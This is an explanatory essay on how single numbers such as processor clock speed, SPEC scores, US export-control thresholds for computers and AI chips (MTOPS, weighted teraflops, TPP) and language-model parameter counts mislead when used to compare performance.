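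Tests outside Apple were less favorable to the Mac. *Clock Speed Is Not Output* (Coffee, 2001) cited a Macintosh enthusiasts' site where a pair of 500 MHz G4s beat both a 1 GHz Athlon, made by Intel's rival AMD, and a 1.4 GHz Pentium 4 in graphics and games. Even that site named the cheaper Athlon system the overall winner. By 2002, G4s were well behind PCs even in Photoshop, according to OSNews' *Benchmark duel Mac vs PC round II*. Apple was right that clock speed couldn't settle the comparison, but its demonstration didn't show that Macs were generally faster.

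### Gigahertz as a selling point

Intel knew that clock speed sold computers. In February 2000, it presented the longer pipeline as a way to reach "the world's highest clock speeds for desktop PCs". When a reporter asked Intel engineer Steve Pawlowski years later whether the high clock speed had been a marketing decision, he said that it might have been, but that people were buying on clock speed at the time (The Register, *Happy 40th birthday, Intel 4004!*, 2011).

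Harris goes further and writes that Intel told its engineers to make a chip that was faster in gigahertz rather than better, but he names no source. The engineers also had technical reasons for the design, and Intel seems to have believed in its future, since a spokesman predicted it would reach 10 GHz. The evidence supports the claim that marketing encouraged the choice, but not that marketing staff forced the design on engineers who expected it to perform worse.

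AMD had boasted about clock speed while its chips were the fastest by that measure. In October 2001, with its market share falling and Intel already at 2 GHz, AMD began selling the Athlon XP under model numbers instead of clock speeds. The 1.53 GHz version was sold as the 1800+. According to TWICE, a trade magazine for electronics retailers, AMD executives explained that this chip would run as fast as a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4. Officially, however, AMD compared it with its own earlier Athlons.

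In *AMD's Athlon XP*, a review for the website AnandTech, Shimpi (2001) thought AMD's ratings were conservative but that the company wanted buyers to see "1800+" and think "1.8 GHz". According to Tom's Hardware's *Performance Matters*, AMD barred makers of approved motherboards from showing the real clock frequency on the start-up screen.

AMD based the first four Athlon XP model numbers directly on clock speed. The chips running at 1,333, 1,400, 1,467 and 1,533 MHz were called 1500+, 1600+, 1700+ and 1800+, so each extra 67 MHz added 100 to the name. Ranking these chips by clock speed would therefore have given the same order as ranking them by model number. The new number was useful only for comparing an Athlon with a Pentium, and for that it may well have been a better guide than the true clock speed. It also let AMD keep selling to people who wanted a large number, like the students who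 chose cameras by their megapixels.

Makers of expensive business servers also argued over clock speed. In June 2002, Sun Microsystems executive David Yen said that clock speed was becoming "a marketing gimmick", according to eWeek's *Sparcs Fly as Sun Touts New Chip* (2002). But the plan he was presenting identified Sun's future chips by their clock speed, a practice he attributed to tradition.

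Yen argued that a chip containing several processors could run many programs faster than one with a higher clock speed. Ravi Arimilli, who led the development of a new IBM chip, replied that clock speed was still a legitimate measure for such chips if they had wide enough connections to memory. According to MIT Technology Review's *Watching the Clock* (2002), he also said that business customers already considered several measures, including how fast their own software ran. Each man's position suited his company, since IBM's Power4 ran at 1.3 GHz and Sun's fastest chips at about 1 GHz. Sun and AMD were discussing a new measure, which Yen wanted to be "simple enough that people still intuitively get it", but no such measure replaced gigahertz in the shops.

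### How heat ended the race

Rising power use helped end the gigahertz race, which criticism alone might not have done. The power a chip uses in switching is proportional to its clock rate and to the square of its voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If both rise by 20 percent, switching power rises by about 73 percent, and nearly all of it becomes heat. The first Pentium 4 used 55 watts. Pawlowski told The Register that Intel had its "wake-up call" when customers refused to go beyond 130 watts per processor in servers. AMD's Opteron performed well with less power, and hot chips were poorly suited to laptops.

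Intel nevertheless lengthened the pipeline again, to 31 stages, in the version code-named Prescott. *The Microarchitecture of the Intel Pentium 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (2004) gives higher frequencies as the reason.

Intel was already preparing to market its chips by processor number instead of clock speed, which was a misleading measure of performance. In March 2004 it confirmed that it would group new processors into 300, 500 and 700 series, a change it had planned for more than two years, according to *Intel To Play Down Clock Speeds in New Naming Plan* (Hachman, 2004). The company's spokesman compared the scheme to BMW's names for its cars. On a list of forthcoming chips that AnandTech published, Intel warned that its processor numbers "are not a measure of performance".

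In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to Prescott, and a related server chip, Jayhawk. A spokesman told eWeek that work on dual-core chips, which have two processors on one piece of silicon, had gone well enough to make both unnecessary. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* instead linked the decision to power consumption and trouble producing high-frequency chips. The explanations are compatible, because heat was a good reason to want dual-core chips sooner.

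That October, Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Its chief executive, Craig Barrett, told Gibson (2004, *Intels Barrett*) that the company called its change of direction "the right-hand turn". Chipmakers could keep adding transistors, but running them all faster produced too much heat. By the simple power rule above, two cores at 80 percent of the original clock speed use about as much power as one core at full speed and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

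Software gets that benefit only if it can divide its work between the cores. A program that can't would run more slowly on the dual-core chip in this example. Needle (2005) reported in *Multi-Core?* that Robert Colwell, a former chief processor architect at Intel, attributed the change far more to the difficulty of cooling faster chips than to demand from users.

In 2005 Apple announced that it would switch to Intel processors. Intel's Core 2, released in 2006, was based on the company's more efficient laptop chips and matched the performance of Intel's previous desktop design at little more than half the clock speed.

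### Standard programs and tuning for them

Engineers and large customers already had a better way to compare processors than clock speed. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes suites of programs for computer makers to run. For each program, the maker divides a reference machine's run time by its own machine's run time. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. Because the score is based on run time, it reflects the number of instructions, the cycles per instruction and the clock rate.

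The SPECint95 benchmark could produce results that its sponsors disliked. Gwennap (1999), in the newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, noted that the benchmark's main creators made RISC workstation chips, which used simplified instruction sets, and wanted to demonstrate their chips' superiority. In 1999, AMD's Athlon and Intel's Pentium III Xeon beat nearly all of those chips on it.

Benchmark scores depend on the compiler as well as the chip, and manufacturers tuned their compilers to the tests. One company set 18 compiler options for a single program in the 1992 benchmark suite and used a different combination for each of the other programs. In November 2001, Sun advertised benchmark scores up to 72 percent higher for a chip whose clock was only about 100 MHz faster. Since run time equals the number of cycles divided by clock speed, the new system must have needed about a third fewer cycles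 on the program with the largest gain. Much of the improvement came from a new compiler, an analyst said in eWeek's *Sun Promotes Upcoming 1GHz UltraSPARC Chip* (2001), and most customers don't recompile their software when they buy a new processor.

Sun also called IBM's scores unrealistic, because IBM had let one processor use fast on-chip memory that several processors would normally share. The analyst replied that IBM had no choice, since the test measured a single processor. Seven months later, Yen dismissed SPEC scores as misleading, arguing that some new chips had enough on-chip memory to hold a whole test program but not customers' larger programs. The objection was sound, though Sun had an obvious interest in making it.

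In a more blatant case, SPEC ruled in 2024 that an Intel compiler had applied a shortcut based on advance knowledge of one program in SPEC's 2017 suite and its data, and that the shortcut had little use elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reported that SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 published results. The program was one of ten in the main integer test, so doubling its speed would raise the overall score by about 7 percent.

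SPEC limits this kind of tuning by publishing a "base" score, for which companies must compile all programs in the same language with the same options. It also replaces the programs from time to time, which makes old shortcuts useless and lets SPEC make the tests larger as chips' memory grows. The latest suite, SPEC CPU 2026, was in use by May 2026, when jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) examined how its programs behave on a 5.7 GHz Intel processor.

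## American export limits on computers and chips, 1993 to 2026

From 1991 to 2006, while shoppers compared computers by clock speed, the American government set export limits on computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Companies needed a licence to ship the fastest computers to countries such as China and Russia, because engineers use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines. Since October 2022 the government has applied similar limits to AI chips.

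### How exporters calculated MTOPS

Exporters calculated a computer's MTOPS from its design, without running a program on it. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls, gives the method in three steps.

The exporter started with the highest number of operations per second that each part of the processor could theoretically perform. An addition of whole numbers counted for only a third as much as a floating-point operation. The exporter then adjusted each rate for word length, the number of bits in the numbers that the part handled:

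adjustment = 1/3 + word length ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. The exporter then added up the processors' ratings, counting the fastest in full and the others at a discount. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) counts the others at 75 percent if all the processors share memory. If they have separate memories, the weight falls to 30 percent or less for each processor beyond the 256th. Exporters did not add together computers on a local area network.

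Apple's PowerPC G4 chip of 1999 makes a good example. In each cycle, its vector unit could do four 32-bit additions and four 32-bit multiplications, while its ordinary floating-point unit did one 64-bit addition and one multiplication. The rule treated adding and multiplying as separate parts, so for the 450 MHz version the calculation is:

| Part | Millions of operations per second | Adjustment | Result |
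|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vector additions | 1,800 | 2/3 | 1,200 |
| Vector multiplications | 1,800 | 2/3 | 1,200 |
| Ordinary additions | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Ordinary multiplications | 450 | 1 | 450 |

One of the 1,200s counts in full and everything else at 75 percent, which gives 1,200 + 0.75 × 2,100 = 2,775 MTOPS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains why officials wanted one figure. A rating system had to be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and it had to produce "a single rating number for a given computer". An exporter and an official using the same formula would get the same answer, whereas benchmark scores depend partly on software.

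Under the 1994 rule, officials could use a company's advertising as evidence when rating a computer. If a manufacturer's brochure claimed that parts of the computer worked simultaneously, officials were to assume that they did, so an exaggerated claim could raise the computer's legal rating.

### Limits that followed the market

When the controls began, there were only a few supercomputers in the world, and American companies made almost all of them. In 1992 the Commerce Department set the threshold for a high-performance computer at 195 MTOPS. The United States wanted to raise this to 2,000, but Japan, the other main producer, would agree only to 1,500, which became the definition of a supercomputer in February 1994. Sales to China still needed a licence at a lower threshold, 260 MTOPS.

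In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences, while exports to tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya were almost impossible. China, Russia, India and Israel were among the 50 countries in tier 3, where the limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the later changes. *Export Controls* (GAO, 2000) examines the reasons for several of them. GAO, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), audits the government for Congress. In the table, dates from 1999 onwards are announcement dates.

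| Date | Limit for China and Russia (MTOPS) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 as the definition of a supercomputer | New agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilians | Worldwide spread of powerful computers and the end of the Cold War |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilians | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilians | Faster mass-market processors expected within six months |
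| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard for control, but the law required a limit |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors expected in early 2002 |

The increase from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS is nearly a thousandfold. Between February 1994 and January 2002, the figure in the table doubled about every 14 months on average. Faster chips account for only part of this growth, because officials also based their calculations on more processors per machine, with eight in the August 2000 calculation and 32 in the one for 2002.

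Congress had tried to make presidents justify these increases. For each one, a 1997 law required the president to report on whether other countries could supply such computers, on all the military uses of computers up to the new limit, and on how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 military applications. A 1998 study that the administration had sponsored listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between the old civilian limit and the new one.

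### The Power Mac G4 as a weapon

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. In a television advertisement, tanks surrounded the computer while a narrator said the US government had classified it as a weapon. Apple also called it a supercomputer because it could perform more than one gigaflop, or a billion floating-point operations a second. People retelling the story often assume it was illegal to export any computer faster than one gigaflop.

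There was no such limit. The rules measured computers in MTOPS, and the official formula gives about 2,470, 2,775 and 3,080 for the 400, 450 and 500 MHz versions of the G4. All three were above the 2,000 limit for military buyers in tier 3 countries and well below the 7,000 limit for civilian buyers there. However, the 1997 law also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

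A civilian customer in China could therefore buy a G4 without a licence unless one of those departments objected. Customers in tier 1, where Apple had its main markets, faced no restriction. Customers in Iran could not easily get a G4, but controls on Iran began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s.

President Clinton had already announced higher limits in July 1999, a month before Apple launched the computer, but the new notification level could not take effect until six months after the report to Congress. McLoughlin and Fergusson date enforcement to February 2000, when the notification level rose to 6,500 MTOPS, more than twice the rating of the fastest G4. The restriction Apple used in its advertisement thus lasted about five months after the launch.

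The government controlled the G4 as a dual-use good, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, and never legally as a weapon. The Commerce Department handled the licences. The 2001 control list refers exporters of certain computers specially designed to model missiles to the State Department, which licenses arms, but leaves ordinary digital computers with Commerce. The claim that the G4 was a supercomputer had a better basis, since it easily exceeded the 1,500 MTOPS in the 1994 definition, though that was a low standard for a supercomputer by 1999.

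Apple's joke that Pentium PCs were harmless was fair by the same formula, but only briefly. Intel's fastest chip when the G4 came out, the 600 MHz Pentium III, rates 1,400 MTOPS. A Pentium III would pass 2,000 MTOPS at about 860 MHz, a speed Intel reached the following spring. Apple used an outdated export limit to advertise the G4's performance. The G4's rating did reflect a fast vector unit, but it also showed that the limit, set in 1996, would soon apply to ordinary personal computers.

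### Clusters and the failure of MTOPS

By 2000, a buyer could get around the limit by connecting ordinary computers into a cluster, which divides a large calculation among them. Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed this in February 2000. In August 2000, the government set the limit for China and Russia at 28,000 MTOPS per machine, although buyers could assemble much more powerful clusters from machines that needed no license.

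Livermore estimated that connecting the computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. One research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster. Raising the limit to 70,000 would have removed the inconsistency only until someone built a bigger cluster.

Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence. Its main weakness was that it measured the most a processor could do if it never had to wait, ignoring how quickly a processor could get data from memory and how quickly processors could exchange results. GAO exaggerated when it wrote that the figure depended heavily, perhaps exclusively, on clock speed. The formula also counted operations per cycle, so a G4 rates more than two and a half times as high as a Pentium III at the same clock speed.

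MTOPS had once been a better measure. At a meeting in December 1997, officials, academics and industry representatives concluded that it still worked for single processors, but that the actual performance of whole systems could differ from the calculated figure by up to a factor of two. They recommended reviewing any such measure every two years. An error of that size would be tolerable in an initial screening, but a rule that treated each computer in a cluster as a separate machine was a much bigger problem.

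Still, a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was not equivalent to a supercomputer with the same rating. Livermore found clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build. Some problems also can't be split among machines working at the same time, and the Defense Department worried most about computers that could solve militarily important problems of this kind.

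GAO collected twelve ideas for repairing or replacing the controls, none of which the government had fully assessed. One was to count processors, but computer experts could not agree on what a processor was. Another was to measure real work with a standard test program, but the result would change with the operating system, and designers could tune their machines to the test. A third was to require licences for any computer fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 fastest. That limit would rise automatically as technology improved, but a computer's rank would not show whether it was dangerous.

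### The increase to 190,000

President Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, after a coalition of computer companies asked for a change. His report to Congress named ten manufacturers and predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available within months. When auditors contacted the ten manufacturers for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making such a server. A market research firm had no record of any shipping in the first quarter of 2002.

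Demand was also small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Defense officials told GAO that the market and what the administration believed it could control, rather than military uses, had determined the new level. According to Defense's figures, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of its computing needs.

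The Commerce Department disagreed, saying that it had consulted other departments and reviewed the worldwide market. The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but argued that clusters had made the controls unworkable anyway. GAO had changed its position on clusters since 2000, when it cited them as proof that the limit was ineffective. In 2002 it stressed how hard they were to operate and warned that a higher limit would spare countries of concern that difficulty.

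The two arguments are compatible if the controls could delay a weapons programme but not stop it. A 2001 report from the agency that runs the American nuclear laboratories supports this, concluding that more computing power would let weapons designers finish studies faster, and that a computer with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would already help Chinese designers significantly. But computers did not become militarily useful at any particular speed. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the well-known example of the F-22 fighter, which American engineers designed with a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS.

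Officials had good reason to consider what foreign buyers could get elsewhere. If a Chinese laboratory can buy an equivalent Japanese machine, refusing an American licence mostly hurts the American company. But other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates such controls internationally, still had a limit of 28,000. According to the Defense Department, Japan had sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001.

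Who bought a computer could also matter more than its exact speed. In the 1990s Russia evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, after the United States had refused to approve exports for nuclear purposes. Raising or lowering the limit would not have helped officials learn where those computers were going. By January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 checks on computers in China, some on machines so old that the controls no longer covered them.

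### Weighted teraflops

In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS overrated ordinary chips. By then most of them had multimedia instructions for short numbers, and counting those could overstate a computer's ability to do scientific work by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also failed to distinguish ordinary chips from the vector processors in some supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers.

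The new calculation was much simpler:

adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all other processors. Officials chose these weights after looking at what share of peak speed each type achieved on a range of applications, and described the 0.3 as a rough approximation. They set the new limit for tier 3 countries at 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT).

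The formula still did not count most clusters as single computers. The *Practitioner's Guide* rates a 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron core at 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these cores rates 1.6 WT, about twice the limit. But if a buyer puts the same 1,024 cores into four-core servers and connects them with ordinary Ethernet cables, the exporter counts only a single server, so the rating is 0.00624 WT no matter how many servers the buyer adds.

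This makes no sense as a description of computing power, but it is more reasonable as a description of what the government could control. Anyone could buy servers and Ethernet equipment, and Chinese clusters were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Cray's special network was harder to replace. The 2006 measure therefore had a narrower purpose than MTOPS. It was meant to pick out unusual machines that a country could not easily assemble for itself.

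The government's explanations did not improve after the change of unit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report on the new limit again failed to meet all three legal requirements. The limit also kept rising. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reports that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on an increase in December 2009 and that the president sent Congress the required report in February 2011.

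### Total processing performance

Weighted teraflops were a poor measure of AI chips because the 2006 formula ignored arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, while training a language model mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that could do only 16-bit arithmetic would have rated zero, however fast it was.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a new test for chips going to China. An exporter needed a licence if a chip reached 4,800 on a new scale of processing speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. A year later the Bureau named the scale total processing performance, with this definition:

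TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

The 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate combines a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can do 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second with 16-bit numbers:

2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so its TPP is the same. The word-length adjustment in MTOPS had a similar purpose but discounted short numbers less. Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, but TPP excludes that gain.

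The A100 met both conditions, exceeding the processing threshold by only 4 percent and exchanging data at exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, with the same processing speed but a connection of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it made the H800 by cutting the connection speed of its newer H100 from 900 to 400 GB/s. Like the law schools that studied their ranking formula, Nvidia changed a feature the rule measured and kept as much as it could of what customers wanted.

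The H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it freely because the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions. A slower connection matters most in large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Engineers can partly make up for it with careful programming, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

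On 17 October 2023 the Bureau removed connection speed from the test. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and the H800. To discourage companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones, the Bureau also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

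Exporters had to notify the government before shipping chips in a second band below those levels. This band covered data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

### Why the H20 suited running models

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, could do 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP was therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 limit. Its area was about 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2.9, also below the 3.2 limit. Nvidia could sell it without a licence or advance notice.

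The H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it had more memory and could read it faster. The table compares the main data-centre versions of the chips. The first four have 80 gigabytes of memory, and the H20 has 96.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Connection to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 |
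| H800 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, all active and stored in one byte each, reading the 70 gigabytes takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and about 21 on the H100. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes less than half a millisecond on the H20 and less than a tenth of one on the H100. For a single user, the H20 could therefore write up to 57 tokens per second and the H100 up to 48, although the H100 has a far higher TPP.

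The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them to write a token for each user. On the same simple assumptions, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters at about 37 users, while the H100 reaches that point at nearly 300. Training and processing long prompts also involve many tokens at a time, so the H100 would be up to 6.7 times as fast at those tasks.

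The H20 was thus poor for training large models but good for generating answers, especially when users wanted them quickly. The experts GAO interviewed in 2000 had complained that MTOPS left out the time a processor spends getting data from memory, and TPP left it out too. This omission mattered more as developers began training models to write long chains of reasoning before answering, which means generating many more tokens.

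### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, so officials were no longer relying on TPP alone. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

The government soon changed course. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25 percent share. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second.

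The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new policy into a rule in January 2026. Exporting chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China still required a licence. If a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, however, officials would consider applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to check the chips' specifications.

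The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X is closer to them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6 terabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, exceeds both. The 2026 rule corrected the omission that had made the H20 possible, but it also opened the way for chips with more than six times the H20's TPP.

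## Parameter counts of language models, 2019 to 2026

Parameter counts are appealing for the same reason as MTOPS and TPP: nobody has to run a test to get them. A developer knows a model's count before training starts, and anyone with the model file can check it. Between 2019 and 2021, AI companies announced one language model after another as the largest yet. Then changes in how developers build models made the count a much less reliable guide to what a model can do, and several leading companies stopped publishing it.

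### From 1.5 billion to a trillion

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, "more than 10X the parameters" of its predecessor, GPT, and more than ten times the training data. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive or abusive text, so it released the model in stages by size, starting with a version with 117 million parameters. In May it added one with 345 million, which it considered riskier than the smallest version but much less risky than the largest. It released the full model in November.

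Besides size, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version and how soon others could build something similar. Companies soon used parameter counts to compare models that differed in design and training data, whereas the OpenAI versions shared both.

| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---:|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 117 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
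| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | Google | 1.6 trillion |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1.75 trillion |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion |

Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* introduced its model as "the largest model ever published at 17 billion parameters", and cited a trend for larger models to give better results. The Register (2020) repeated the claim and listed the sizes of three rival models. In *Microsoft unveils 'largest ever' AI natural language model*, ITPro wrote of "a record-breaking 17 billion parameters". Microsoft had lost the record by the time DeepLearning.AI, an education company, summarised the research in *Bigger is Better* and compared the field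 to "an arms race".

GPT-3 broke the record for parameter count three months after it was last set. Brown and colleagues wrote that it had ten times more parameters than "any previous non-sparse language model". They also listed six earlier models, ranging from 100 million to 17 billion parameters, described this growth as an increase in "capacity", and wrote that each increase had brought improvements.

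The word "non-sparse" mattered because Google researchers had built a sparse model with 137 billion parameters in 2017. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0 were also sparse, but news reports called Wu Dao ten times the size of GPT-3, which used all its parameters for every token.

Four months after Wu Dao, Microsoft and Nvidia titled their announcement of Megatron-Turing "the World's Largest and Most Powerful Generative Language Model", although the model had less than a third as many parameters as Wu Dao. Only the body of the announcement limited the claim to "monolithic" models, meaning non-sparse ones.

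### The 100-trillion rumour

In a 2020 online talk about GPT-3, the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman compared the model's 175 billion parameters with the human brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He also speculated about a future model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

The rumour about GPT-4 got an apparently better source in August 2021, when Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years. Cerebras was then launching hardware that it said could handle models of up to 120 trillion parameters, so Feldman had a commercial interest in people expecting models that large.

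In September, an article on the website Towards Data Science stated the figure as fact in its headline. Altman said at an online meeting that month that GPT-4 would not be nearly so large, according to an attendee's notes, but the figure kept spreading. By the winter of 2022, people were sharing a picture of GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle labelled GPT-4. When an interviewer for StrictlyVC asked Altman about it in January 2023, he called it "complete bullshit". Two months later, Fridman told Altman on his podcast that the picture came from a talk Fridman had given, and that he should have written "GPT-N" to mean some later model.

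A rough calculation would have cast doubt on the rumour. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on only as much text as GPT-3 would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 570 times GPT-3's compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind recommended in 2022, it would take 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, about 12,000 times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs probably reached in 2025.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Citing competition and safety, the company gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size)" or about training compute in its technical report. Semafor reported 1 trillion parameters that month, and in July the research firm SemiAnalysis reported about 1.8 trillion, in a sparse design. OpenAI confirmed neither figure. Many analysts adopted SemiAnalysis's figure, which is about one fifty-fifth of the 100 trillion parameters rumoured before the release.

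Withholding GPT-4's parameter count made it harder for rivals to copy the design, and people had to judge the model by what it could do. But outsiders could no longer check claims about its size or calculate its training compute, as they could for GPT-3.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, using about the same training compute. DeepMind had introduced Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, in December 2021. The DeepMind team that revised the scaling laws in 2022 calculated that Gopher was far too large for that amount of compute. To test this, the team trained the smaller Chinchilla on more than four times as much text.

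The 6ND formula gives similar training compute for both:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla won clearly:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (a varied collection of tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

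By this formula, Chinchilla had 17 percent more compute. On the 2020 scaling curve, that would lower the loss by less than 1 percent, so it can't explain much of the difference. DeepMind also changed some details of the training method, but the result matched DeepMind's prediction from experiments on hundreds of smaller models.

Megatron-Turing was an even more extreme case, with 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion training tokens, about half a token per parameter. Its training took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 50 percent more than Chinchilla's. A ranking by parameter count would have put it far ahead of Chinchilla, but it scored 76.6 percent on LAMBADA, lower than Chinchilla, which had less than a seventh as many parameters.

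Size still mattered, since a model with 70 million parameters could not have done the same with any amount of text. But a parameter count does not show how much text a model was trained on. Comparing two models therefore requires at least the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training text (D), and publicity about the race in parameter counts had covered only N.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

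A design called mixture of experts also weakened the link between parameter count and capability. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of its large layers with sets of smaller networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. Developers can therefore add experts, which raises the parameter count, while hardly changing the arithmetic per token.

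Google researchers saw in 2021 that a model's total parameter count could mislead. William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer compared two versions of their Switch Transformer, one with 1.6 trillion parameters and one with 395 billion that did roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token. The smaller version scored 89.6 percent on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, while the larger scored 87.7 percent.

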